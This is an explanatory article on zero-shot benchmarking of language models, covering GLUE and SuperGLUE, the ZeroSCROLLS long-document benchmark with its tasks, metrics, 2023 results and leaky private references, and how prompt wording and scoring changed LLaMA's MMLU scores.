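# Zero-shot evaluation of language models with test-only benchmarks and private reference answers

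## Zero-shot testing and the older practice of training on a benchmark

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The rule scores each answer against a gold reference, which is the answer, summary, software patch or test suite that the benchmark treats as correct. The references are private if the organisers withhold them so that nobody else can compute a score.

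The data for a task usually comes in three parts. Developers fit a model to the training set, make choices about it with the validation set (many papers say "development set"), and measure it on the test set. Some recent benchmarks are test-only, with no training set and at most a few validation examples to show the format. A model tested this way works zero-shot, which means from an instruction alone, with no solved examples and no earlier training on the benchmark. As late as 2020, developers usually trained a model on a benchmark before testing it, and the case for zero-shot testing grew out of the weaknesses of that practice.

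### One question under both regimes

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) includes an example from a task called BoolQ. The model receives a short encyclopedia passage about Barq's, an American root beer that the Coca-Cola Company bottles, and is asked whether Barq's is a Pepsi product. The reference answer is "No".

Under the older practice, a developer took a model pretrained on general text and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples of the one task being tested. BoolQ supplied 9,427 examples with answers for this purpose. The developer put a small classifier with two outputs, yes and no, on top of the model and adjusted the model's weights (the numbers that training changes) until its outputs agreed with the training answers. The finished model needed no instructions, because it took in a passage and a question and could only output yes or no. BERT,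 a 2018 Google model, reached 77.4% accuracy on the BoolQ test set this way, compared with 62.3% for always giving the more common answer.

A zero-shot test leaves the model's weights unchanged. The tester writes a prompt (the text the model receives) that contains the passage, the question and a request to answer yes or no. A few-shot test also leaves the weights unchanged but adds a handful of solved examples to the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) included 32 solved BoolQ examples in the prompt for OpenAI's GPT-3, which scored 76.4%, a point below BERT's score after training on thousands of examples.

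*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) expresses the difference in terms of probabilities. A system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same passage might call for a summary, a translation or a yes-or-no answer. Fine-tuning builds the task into the weights in advance, whereas a prompted model has to interpret the task from text along with the rest of the input.

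This creates a problem that the fine-tuned classifier did not have. A prompted model may reply that Coca-Cola bottles the drink, which is true, but a rule that looks for "No" will mark it wrong. For questions with a fixed list of answers, Brown and colleagues avoided this by computing the probability GPT-3 gave each permitted answer and taking the most likely one, instead of letting the model write freely. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) noticed a flaw in this otherwise sound procedure. A model can spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which makes the word "yes" look less likely than it should. To address this, they listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt.

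### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the submission server

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation) from existing datasets. Its nine English tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had a public training set, ranging from 634 to about 393,000 examples. They hoped the small training sets would favour models that carried knowledge over from one task to another.

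GLUE scored systems through a submission server, which compares uploaded answers with private gold references and returns the result. Developers downloaded the test questions, ran their system on them and uploaded its predictions to the GLUE website, which showed a score for each task and the unweighted average of the nine. Wang and colleagues obtained private test labels for three of the tasks from the datasets' creators, and a fourth group gave them new, unpublished examples for another task. The other five tasks were not guaranteed to have private answers, so GLUE, the standard example of a hidden-answer benchmark, hid its answers only in part. The website also limited each user to two submissions a day. With unlimited submissions, a developer could try a hundred variants and keep the one that scored best, which would fit the system to the hidden answers without the developer seeing them.

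Other servers asked for the model itself and ran it on the organisers' machines. This worked less well as models grew. Brown and colleagues found GPT-3 too large for many test servers, so they reported validation scores for most datasets with private test sets and submitted few-shot results for only three.

GLUE became "a general marker of progress" for the field, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), but scores on it rose quickly. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and BERT 80.2. By early July 2019 the best entry scored 88.4, above the 87.1 that researchers had estimated for human non-experts. SuperGLUE replaced it with eight harder tasks and a stricter limit of two submissions a day and six a month, but kept the same basic design. Wang and colleagues required every task to have existing public training data, because they thought newly created datasets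 risky, while private test labels were only a preference. For their main baseline they fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, so a single system on the leaderboard could be eight separately fine-tuned models.

### What the fine-tuned score measured

A score obtained in this way depends on the pretrained model, the method of training it further, and the data used for that training. SuperGLUE's baselines show how much the last two matter. The same pretrained BERT averaged 69.0 when fine-tuned directly on the benchmark, and 71.5 when Wang and colleagues first trained it on larger related datasets before fine-tuning.

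WNLI, a GLUE task about what a pronoun refers to, is a more striking case. None of the original baselines beat 65.1%, the accuracy from always giving the more common label, and many later entrants submitted that label for every example. Then several groups found a way to generate additional training examples, and the best accuracy rose to 90.4%. Stronger pretrained models had arrived in the meantime, but Wang and colleagues attribute the advance to the extra data. The new score therefore reflected a good deal of data engineering as well as the model's grasp of pronouns.

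The supplied training data also taught models things that nobody meant to test. A model trained on BoolQ's 9,427 examples learns to answer yes or no, and learns which answer is more common. A more serious problem is that models also learn patterns left by the people paid to write test items. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied datasets in which a model reads a premise and must decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote a contradiction by saying that she was *not* taking money for them, and a neutral sentence by adding that she was selling them to provide for her family. Such habits were so regular that a simple word-counting classifier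 did well on the datasets without seeing any premises. The data still contain these patterns. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the leading signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the hypotheses.

Wang and colleagues ran a check that bears on whether such a classifier knows anything about inference, although they ran it for a different purpose. For GLUE, they had written a separate diagnostic set by hand, keeping the sentences in each pair as alike as possible to limit superficial cues. They trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on two of the crowdsourced datasets and tested them on the diagnostic set. The classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels, because the cues they had learned were specific to the datasets they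 were trained on.

Dataset quirks could also lower a model's score. In WNLI, some validation items repeated a sentence from the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorised its training examples would get them wrong. One of the GLUE baselines scored 9.9% on that validation set. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so the result strongly suggests memorisation.

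### Answering from a prompt

The alternative to fine-tuning became practical in steps. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, only to predict text, using some eight million web pages. Radford and colleagues then tried to get it to perform particular tasks through the wording of the prompt alone. For reading comprehension, they gave the model a document, a conversation about it and the characters "A:", and took what came next as the answer. On CoQA, a dataset of such conversations, GPT-2 scored 55 F1, a measure of word overlap between an answer and the gold reference. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 question–answer pairs. For summaries, the prompt was an article followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read". Removing this hint lowered the score by 6.4 points, so it clearly helped, but the summaries barely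 beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues called the zero-shot performance far from usable in practice.

They also used the word "zero-shot" more loosely than later writers do. Their translation prompt contained several English sentences paired with French ones, which would now count as few-shot. A year later, Brown and colleagues distinguished the terms more clearly and tested GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, under each condition separately. They wanted to do without training sets for three reasons. Collecting thousands of labelled examples for every new task is impractical. People usually need only a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples. Finally, a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can exploit accidental patterns in it, so that a score nominally at human level "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task". Only the last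 reason concerns measurement, and the hypothesis-only classifiers are good evidence for it.

With 32 examples per task in the prompt, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on the SuperGLUE test sets, slightly above the fine-tuned BERT but far below the best fine-tuned system of the time, which scored 89.0. The effect of leaving out the examples varied widely between benchmarks. GPT-3 reached 81.5 F1 on CoQA zero-shot, against 85.0 few-shot. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, its score rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5% few-shot. The examples can hardly have taught the model enough facts to explain this gain. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the expected style of answer, were unlike those in GPT-3's training data.

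The LAMBADA dataset tests whether a language model can supply the last word of a passage. Without being told, the model can't know that the passage must end there, so it also gives weight to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, but 86.4% when a few examples presented the task as filling in a blank. Some zero-shot failures therefore reflect uncertainty about what the tester wants. Brown and colleagues concede that the zero-shot condition can be "unfairly hard", and note that a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200 metres would not know which columns to include either.

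Instruction tuning reduced this handicap. It fine-tunes a model once, on many tasks phrased as instructions, in the hope that the model learns to follow instructions in general. Wei and colleagues produced a model called FLAN by training a Google model with 137 billion weights on 62 datasets, with ten hand-written phrasings for each. They sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task and tested each group on a version of the model that had not trained on any of it. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It also beat few-shot GPT-3 by a wide margin on several of them, including BoolQ, though the underlying model was already strong on BoolQ. Training on the same datasets without the instructions gave much worse results on unseen tasks, which suggests that extra training alone does not explain the gain. But models with 8 billion weights or fewer got worse at unseen tasks after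 instruction tuning, and the gain mostly vanished on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, obtained a similar result with a far smaller model. Their T0, with 11 billion weights, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task that T0 had not been trained on. They were also stricter about what "zero-shot" permits. FLAN's count of 20 out of 25 uses, for each dataset, the phrasing that did best on validation examples. Sanh and colleagues instead reported the median over all their phrasings, because choosing the best one lets information from labelled examples into a test that is supposed to use none.

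By 2023, developers could reasonably expect a general model to attempt an unfamiliar task on request, and Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues (2023) argued in *ZeroSCROLLS* that such models needed to be evaluated without task-specific fine-tuning. A score obtained without supplied training data is meant to measure the abilities a model already has, but the model may already have practised similar tasks. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, so a model that has read them has in effect trained on question answering. Instruction tuning adds deliberate training on tasks. A benchmark's organisers can choose not to supply a training set, but they cannot control what other data the developer used.

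### Withholding training data and withholding answers

Test-only benchmarks with private gold references withhold both training data and test answers. These two decisions are separate, though easy to confuse. GLUE supplied training data for every task but hid test answers. An organiser could also publish test questions with their answers and provide no training data.

Withholding training data makes it harder for a model to learn a benchmark's answer format, balance of labels and annotators' habits, and so to score well for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Hiding the test answers doesn't prevent this, because in the older practice the training and test items came from the same source and reflected the same people's habits. A classifier that has learned to treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction can use that shortcut on a private test set as easily as on a public one.

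Withholding answers helps guard against leakage, which is any way that test questions or answers reach a model or its developer before or during the test. Leakage into a model's training data is usually called contamination. A model that has read the gold references on a web page can repeat them when given only an instruction, even if the benchmark has no training set. Keeping the references private prevents this, provided that nobody can reconstruct them from other sources. Such reconstruction was possible for one SuperGLUE task, on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, because the labels derived from example sentences in public dictionaries. Wang and colleagues forbade entrants to use those sources, but the ban depended largely on good faith because entrants ran their systems on their own machines and uploaded only predictions.

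A benchmark's questions and source texts can appear in a model's training data even when its answers are private. Radford and colleagues found about 15% of CoQA's news documents in GPT-2's training data, and the model scored about 3 F1 points higher on those documents, although CoQA's questions and answers were released too late to be included. Brown and colleagues had a similar concern about PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with private labels. GPT-3 set a new record of 82.8% on PIQA's official server, but they marked the result with an asterisk because their own check had flagged the dataset for possible contamination.

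## ZeroSCROLLS, a benchmark rebuilt without training data

ZeroSCROLLS grew out of *SCROLLS* (2022), a benchmark of the older kind. SCROLLS, short for Standardized CompaRison Over Long Language Sequences, combined seven existing English datasets. Their inputs run to thousands of words and include government reports, television scripts, meeting transcripts and whole novels. Many language models of the time could not handle texts that long. BART, a widely used model from 2019, reads at most 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the average government report in SCROLLS has 7,886 words. Researchers had proposed many designs for handling longer inputs, but had tested them in ways that made them hard to compare.

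SCROLLS followed GLUE's procedure, with a submission server that averaged the results from its seven datasets. Each dataset kept its original training, validation and test sets, for a total of close to 120,000 examples. The SCROLLS team fine-tuned two baselines, BART and the Longformer Encoder-Decoder (LED), a related model built for long inputs. LED averaged 29.16 when it read up to 16,384 tokens, and BART averaged 29.01 when it read only the first 1,024, so reading up to sixteen times as much text made almost no difference to the overall score.

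ContractNLI, one of the seven datasets, is another case where many answers could be guessed from the balance of labels in the training set. The model reads a non-disclosure agreement and decides whether a legal statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset has 607 contracts but reuses the same 17 statements across them. Giving each statement its most common label, without reading the contract, scored 66.0%, and the best fine-tuned baseline scored 77.4%.

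In 2023 Shaham and colleagues, all five of whom had worked on SCROLLS, rebuilt it as ZeroSCROLLS, for models that answer from instructions. They dropped ContractNLI, kept the other six datasets and added four tasks. They supplied no training set, limited each task to 500 test items, wrote one instruction per task, and kept the gold references on a submission server. The limit matters because developers often pay for a model by the token. Even 500 questions about novels and film scripts, each with about 49,000 words of input, add up to nearly 25 million words.

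### The ten tasks

| Task | What the model must do | Average input, in words | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | Summarise a government report | 7,273 | 500 | ROUGE |
| SummScreenFD | Summarise a television episode from its script | 5,663 | 337 | ROUGE |
| QMSum | Summarise what a meeting transcript contains on a given query | 10,839 | 281 | ROUGE |
| SQuALITY | Summarise a story in response to a question | 4,971 | 260 | ROUGE |
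| Qasper | Answer a question about a scientific paper | 3,531 | 500 | F1 |
| NarrativeQA | Answer a question about a book or film script | 49,384 | 500 | F1 |
| QuALITY | Choose one of four answers about a story or article | 4,248 | 500 | Accuracy |
| MuSiQue | Combine facts from 20 Wikipedia paragraphs | 1,749 | 500 | F1 |
| SpaceDigest | Estimate the percentage of hotel reviews that are positive | 5,481 | 500 | Exponential similarity |
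| BookSumSort | Put shuffled chapter summaries in order | 6,840 | 500 | Concordance index |

SQuALITY and MuSiQue were existing datasets. Shaham and colleagues mixed 400 answerable MuSiQue questions with 100 whose answers do not appear in the paragraphs, so the task also tests whether a model can identify unanswerable questions. They built the last two tasks, SpaceDigest and BookSumSort, to test whether a model can combine information spread over a whole input. Each SpaceDigest item contains 50 reviews of one hotel with the star ratings removed. Reviews with four or five stars count as positive and those with one or two as negative, and the task leaves out three-star reviews. For BookSumSort, they took chapter summaries of 125 books, made four shuffled versions of each set, and edited out clues to the original order, such as chapter numbers.

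The first version of the benchmark had only test sets, "without training or development data", according to the abstract by Shaham and colleagues. The revised version adds small validation sets. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ZeroSCROLLS*, the description on the benchmark's download page, says they have about 20 examples per task and are "meant for eyeballing alone". The exact counts are 20 for seven of the tasks, 21 for QuALITY, 28 for Qasper and 80 for SQuALITY. The larger counts are probably due to some questions having several reference answers, each stored as a separate row.

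Twenty examples are enough to reveal that a program cuts off its input in the wrong place or prints answers that the scoring code cannot read, but too few for choosing between models or prompts. If a model answers 70% of QuALITY questions correctly in the long run, its score has a standard error of 10 percentage points on 21 questions, compared with about 2 points on 500. A developer who compared ten prompts on the smaller set would mostly be selecting for luck. Fine-tuning on twenty examples would also teach a model little about a task, although a developer could still put one or two of them in the prompt, which would make the test few-shot.

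### One prompt for each task

Every prompt follows the same template, starting with an instruction that describes the task and the desired form of the answer. The document comes next under a heading such as "Report:", followed by the question if there is one. The prompt ends with a heading such as "Summary:" or "Answer:", after which the model writes its response. For GovReport, the model is told to "Write a one-page summary of the report". For NarrativeQA, it is told to answer as concisely as it can, "using a single phrase if possible".

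Long documents often exceed a model's input limit, so the tester cuts off the end and adds a note that part is missing. This happened constantly in NarrativeQA. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, was limited to 8,192 tokens in these tests. That is roughly 6,000 words, or about an eighth of the average book or script in the task.

The prompts differed slightly between models. For chat models, Shaham and colleagues removed the closing heading, since a chat already makes clear whose turn it is, and asked for answers without explanation on the question-answering and aggregation tasks. On those tasks they also asked Claude to mark its final answer with tags, as Anthropic's documentation recommended. Otherwise they used the same prompts for all models for fairness, but acknowledged that prompts fitted to each model, or prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, might give better results.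 Later studies measured how much changes in prompt wording affect scores.

### How the answers become numbers

ROUGE measures the overlap between a generated summary and the reference summary. ZeroSCROLLS, like SCROLLS, uses three versions. The first counts shared single words, the second counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and the third measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The score for a task is the geometric mean of the three. Paraphrases earn no credit, and the SCROLLS team had already named this as their benchmark's main limitation.

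F1 also counts shared words but is meant for short answers. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Before counting, the scoring program converts all text to lowercase and removes punctuation and very common words such as "the". If a question has several reference answers, it uses the best match.

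In an invented example, a question asks where a captain hides a letter, and the reference answer is "inside the clock". A model that answers "inside the clock" gets an F1 of 1. Another model answers, "The captain hides the stolen letter inside the old clock." After the program removes "the", this answer has seven words, and two of them match. Recall is 1, but precision is 2/7, so F1 is 0.44. A third model answers "inside the desk", which is wrong. One of its two remaining words matches the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The correct sentence therefore scores lower than the correct phrase, and even lower than a wrong phrase of the same length as the reference.

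SpaceDigest needed a metric that gives partial credit for a near miss. If p is the true share of positive reviews and q is the model's estimate, both written as fractions, the exponential similarity is

ES = 2^(−10|p − q|)

An exact answer scores 1, and each ten percentage points of error halves the score. If 60% of the reviews are positive and the model outputs 50%, the difference is 0.1 and the score is 2^(−1), or 0.5. An answer of 40% would score 0.25.

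BookSumSort uses the concordance index, the share of chapter pairs that the model puts in the right order. If the correct order is 1, 2, 3 and the model answers 2, 1, 3, it gets two of the three pairs right and scores 0.67. Random orderings average 0.5.

Shaham and colleagues multiplied the scores by 100 and took the unweighted average of the ten tasks. This average is hard to interpret because the tasks' scales have little in common. A random order scores 50 on BookSumSort, whereas no zero-shot model reached 30 on GovReport. The average can be used to rank models, but it is not a percentage of correct answers.

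### The results in 2023

GPT-4 had the highest average, 41.7, followed by Claude with 39.1 and ChatGPT, OpenAI's cheaper chat model, with 34.0. The table compares GPT-4 and Claude with trivial answers that require no reading, and with CoLT5, a Google model for long inputs. CoLT5 had been the best system on SCROLLS after fine-tuning, and it has scores only for the six tasks that came from that benchmark.

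| Task | Trivial answer | Claude | GPT-4 | CoLT5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 22.6 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 41.0 |
| SummScreenFD | 6.7 | 16.1 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| QMSum | 6.7 | 14.6 | 18.5 | 22.5 |
| SQuALITY | 10.5 | 21.0 | 22.6 | – |
| Qasper | 6.1 | 52.3 | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 2.1 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 31.1 |
| QuALITY | 26.6 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 47.0 |
| MuSiQue | 20.0 | 36.1 | 41.1 | – |
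| SpaceDigest | 45.0 | 61.6 | 62.8 | – |
| BookSumSort | 50.0 | 47.4 | 60.5 | – |

The two aggregation tasks were difficult for the models of 2023. On SpaceDigest, which uses hotel reviews, answering "50%" to every item scored 45.0, only four points below ChatGPT's 49.1. On BookSumSort, leaving the chapters in their shuffled order scored 50.0, and only GPT-4 clearly beat that. People found a smaller version of SpaceDigest easy. Five annotators who estimated percentages from sets of ten reviews misjudged 8 of 500 reviews and made no mistakes in adding up their judgements.

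### What fine-tuning supplied

CoLT5 beat GPT-4 on five of the six shared tasks, by almost 15 points on GovReport and by two to four points on the other four. GPT-4 won on QuALITY by 42 points. CoLT5 was fine-tuned but also much smaller, so the comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with a difference in general ability. The size and direction of the gaps on GovReport and QuALITY are still some evidence of what a training set contributes.

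A model fine-tuned on thousands of GovReport's reference summaries, which average 492.5 words, learns how long they are, what they cover and how government agencies phrase them. GPT-4's only guidance on form was the phrase "one-page summary". All the zero-shot models that Shaham and colleagues examined wrote summaries that were too short, which ROUGE penalises heavily. If a model wrote 150 words and every one matched a reference of average length, its recall on single words would be about 30% and its single-word ROUGE score could not exceed 47.

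The trivial answer to GovReport was 500 words cut at random from the report. It scored 22.6, higher than ChatGPT's 21.3. Nobody would prefer the excerpt to ChatGPT's summary, but it had the right length and shared the report's vocabulary. The older SCROLLS results are similar. Copying the opening of each report, up to the length that the training examples suggested, gives a geometric mean of 25.6. BART fine-tuned on the task gives 27.2, above GPT-4's 26.3, although BART read only the first 1,024 tokens. The copying and BART scores come from the full SCROLLS test set and GPT-4's from a sample of at most 500 items, so BART's one-point lead over GPT-4 means little. Still, BART is unlikely to have understood government reports about as well as GPT-4 did, which suggests that much of the GovReport score reflects how closely a summary matches a house style.

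Knowing how a dataset's answers are usually written helps little on QuALITY. The answer is one of four letters, which an instruction can explain completely, and the question writers had an incentive to make the questions depend on large parts of the text. The BART and LED models fine-tuned on QuALITY's training questions scored between 25.8% and 26.8% on new stories, barely above the 25.2% from always choosing the most common letter. GPT-4 scored 89.2%, close to the 93.5% that the SCROLLS paper gives for human agreement. The zero-shot score is the better guide to reading ability here, because a model has less to learn from a training set besides reading.

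### Correct answers in the wrong form

Claude beat GPT-4 by five points on NarrativeQA, although GPT-4 had the better average. Shaham and colleagues checked a sample of 100 questions by hand, ignoring style and format, and judged GPT-4 correct more often than Claude, so the automatic metric had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

They then checked 200 NarrativeQA answers from each model only for whether they had the requested form. Claude's did in 191 cases and GPT-4's in 71. GPT-4 usually wrote a full sentence where the prompt had asked for a phrase, so it lost points in the same way as the correct sentence about the captain's letter. The extra instruction to mark the final answer with tags may have helped Claude keep its answers short, so the difference doesn't reliably measure how well the two models follow instructions.

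GPT-4 also lost points on two other tasks. Flan-UL2, an open model that Google had instruction-tuned, beat it by 6.2 F1 points on Qasper and 10.2 on MuSiQue. When Shaham and colleagues judged samples by hand, GPT-4 came out ahead on Qasper, and Flan-UL2's lead on MuSiQue shrank. Claude's answers to QMSum queries were too long, as were Flan-UL2's summaries of television episodes.

A low F1 score on NarrativeQA can mean either that a model misunderstood the story or that it answered correctly in too many words. GPT-4 was explicitly asked for a single phrase and often ignored the instruction. A user who needs short answers for a database would rightly count that as a failure, but F1 was designed to measure whether an answer is correct, and people read the NarrativeQA column as a measure of how well models understand stories. Fine-tuning had largely hidden this problem, since a model trained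 on thousands of NarrativeQA answers picks up their typical length without being told. Shaham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn that word-overlap metrics can give low scores to answers with the same meaning but different wording or length.

### Were the references secret?

SuperGLUE's dictionary-based task had private labels that entrants could reconstruct from public sources, and ZeroSCROLLS has the same weakness on a larger scale. Nine of its ten tasks use reference answers taken from earlier datasets or web pages, or computed from earlier datasets. The tenth, MuSiQue, comes from an earlier dataset whose questions were assembled from simpler ones. The benchmark's loading script, Hugging Face's *zero scrolls*, links each task to the public source of its data.

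| Task | Where the reference comes from | Obtainable elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| GovReport | The agency's own executive summary | Yes, agencies publish it with the report |
| SummScreenFD | Episode recaps from Wikipedia and TVMaze | Yes, on those sites |
| SpaceDigest | Star ratings in the Space hotel dataset | Yes, by matching the reviews to their ratings |
| BookSumSort | Chapter order in the BookSum dataset | Yes, by matching the summaries, or from the book |
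| NarrativeQA | Answers that annotators wrote from Wikipedia plot summaries | Yes, in the dataset's public release |
| QMSum | Summaries that annotators wrote | Yes, in the dataset's public release |
| Qasper | Answers from researchers who read the papers | Yes, in the dataset's public release |
| SQuALITY | Summaries by hired writers | Probably, in the dataset's public release |
| QuALITY | Majority vote of the question's writer and annotators | Not readily, as the dataset's creators withhold test answers |
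| MuSiQue | Questions composed from simpler published ones | Not directly, if the items come from its hidden test set |

The rebuilding changed little on this point. For SummScreenFD, for example, TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets lists 337 test items in SCROLLS, and ZeroSCROLLS uses all of them. The recaps were on public websites before either benchmark existed. The SCROLLS team had removed GovReport examples in which the summary appeared word for word in the report, so that a model couldn't copy it from the input, but the summaries are also on the agency's website.

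The routes in the table take different amounts of effort. A developer would have to write a program to recover the SpaceDigest percentages, and would know that this was cheating. But a developer can train a model on the GovReport and SummScreenFD answers by accident, because text gathered from the web will include government summaries and Wikipedia articles. Whether this raises the model's score, and by how much, depends on how often the text appeared in training and how well the model retained it.

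Another weakness of NarrativeQA is that its annotators wrote their questions from Wikipedia plot summaries and never needed the full book. A model that has read the plot summary may therefore be able to answer even when the tester has cut off most of the novel. *BEAVER* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for an OpenAI model that received the question without any document. The model scored 10.6 on NarrativeQA, compared with 25.3 when it had the document. On QuALITY, where guessing would give 25, it scored 42.9 without the document. This suggests that some answers come from general knowledge or from clues in the question, although the QuALITY figure is weak evidence because it appears to be 9 correct answers out of only 21.

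The private server therefore protects at most two of the ten tasks from a determined developer, though none of this indicates that anyone looked up the answers. For the other tasks, it mainly prevents repeated tuning against a convenient answer file, and it keeps a copy of the questions with their answers from spreading over the web. Keeping all the answers private would have required writing new questions and answers, which is far more expensive than reusing existing datasets.

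Reusing tasks from SCROLLS also made the "test-only" label less accurate. SCROLLS still offers training sets for six of the ten tasks, so a developer can fine-tune a model on GovReport or Qasper and then submit its answers to ZeroSCROLLS.

### From leaderboard to local test set

Researchers soon began to use ZeroSCROLLS without its private reference answers. *LongLLMLingua* (2023), which presents a method for shortening long prompts, describes the benchmark as having 4,378 problems, the size of the full test set, but reports results on the validation set. *Long-Context Language Modeling with Parallel Context Encoding* (2024) keeps the zero-shot procedure and the metrics but scores models on the larger validation sets of SCROLLS, whose answers are public. Both choices are understandable because the scoring code is also public, and people developing a method want results for every variant within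 minutes, without uploading anything.

Later papers on prompt compression used the same small set. *Prompt Compression with Context-Aware Sentence Encoding for Fast and Improved LLM Inference* (2024) follows LongLLMLingua's protocol and reports an average score of 32.5 for the uncompressed prompts, which average 9,788 tokens. Hu and colleagues reported the same two numbers in March 2026. Their QuALITY score for the uncompressed prompts is 66.7, or 14 correct answers out of 21.

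On a set of this size, small differences between methods carry almost no information. One more correct answer among 21 QuALITY questions adds 4.8 points to that task and about half a point to the average over ten tasks. Hu and colleagues list an average of 32.7 for LongLLMLingua's prompts, shortened to about 2,000 tokens, and 32.5 for the full prompts, a smaller difference than one QuALITY question can make. Shaham and colleagues supplied these examples for inspecting the format, but researchers have used them to compare methods, even though the answers are public and the sampling error is far larger than many of the differences they report.

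Some recent work has also moved away from the benchmark's idea of a fixed model that answers from a prompt. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses six of the tasks to test a method that adjusts a small set of added weights while the model processes each document. The model is trained to predict the document's own words, concentrating on passages where distant context makes the most difference, and then answers the question. The test is still zero-shot in the sense that the model sees no solved examples, but its weights no longer stay fixed. With 32 adjustments per document, the average score of Qwen3-4B, an open Chinese model with about 4 billion weights, rose from 21.4 to 40.3.

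The same study's results for unmodified models show that progress since 2023 has varied by task. Qwen3-8B, a small model by 2026 standards, scored 90.5 with an ordinary prompt on QuALITY, a multiple-choice task. That is slightly above the score of GPT-4, the best system on the task in 2023. On GovReport, a summarization task whose scores depend heavily on length and wording, Qwen3-8B scored 22.5, almost exactly what a random 500-word excerpt had scored three years earlier. The test items and prompts may not be identical, so these comparisons are approximate.

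ZeroSCROLLS is still used, mainly as one of several standard datasets for comparing methods. Its Hugging Face page records 1,034 downloads in a month and still directs readers to the leaderboard, but the data preview fails because the site no longer supports the kind of loading script the benchmark uses. A user's proposed replacement, Hugging Face's *zero_scrolls*, converts the files to a newer format but omits the test sets, leaving only the validation examples. Other benchmarks now cover much of the same material. According to *MiniLongBench* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025), LongBench, which publishes its answers, includes 200 items each from NarrativeQA, Qasper, MuSiQue, GovReport and QMSum. It is unclear whether any of those items also appear in the ZeroSCROLLS test sets, but developers can now get a quick score on this kind of task without a private server.

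## How the wording of a prompt changes a score

In 2023 Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. One of its four tests was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Users noticed that the top-ranked model, Meta's LLaMA, scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the software that ran the test.

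Three programs for testing models on MMLU were in use. The Berkeley team that created MMLU wrote the original, which Meta had adapted. Stanford's was part of its HELM collection of benchmarks, and the leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research laboratory. All three used the same questions and answers. The table shows how each program presented a question about American foreign policy, and what three models scored on all of MMLU.

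| | Berkeley original | Stanford HELM | EleutherAI Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about us foreign policy." | The same, with an extra space | None |
| Before the question | Nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | Nothing | Nothing | "Choices:" |
| After the options | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |
| What counts as the answer | Most probable of the four letters | The text the model generates | Most probable of the four full answers |
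| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model gives "A" a higher probability than B, C or D, but gives the word "Zygote" a higher probability still. The Berkeley program compares only the probabilities of the four letters, so it marks the answer correct. HELM uses the text the model generates, which is "Zygote", and marks it wrong. The Harness scored each complete option, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. It could also divide the sum by the number of tokens to avoid penalizing long options.

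LLaMA-65B lost 14.9 points under the Harness and fell behind Falcon-40B, which it beat under the other two programs. The Harness didn't lower every score, though. GPT-NeoX-20B, which was close to the guessing rate of 25% elsewhere, gained about seven points. The Harness differed from the other programs in both wording and scoring, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. Scoring is the more likely cause of most of the gap, because the Berkeley and HELM prompts also differ slightly in wording, and LLaMA-65B scored almost the same with both. Contributors later changed the Harness to match the original.

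Testers usually run MMLU few-shot, with five solved examples in the prompt, as all three programs did here. A zero-shot tester has to make the same choices of wording and scoring but gives the model no examples of the answer format, so replies like "Zygote" become more likely. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a score caused by wording or formatting that leaves the task the same.

### Layout, instructions and the order of options

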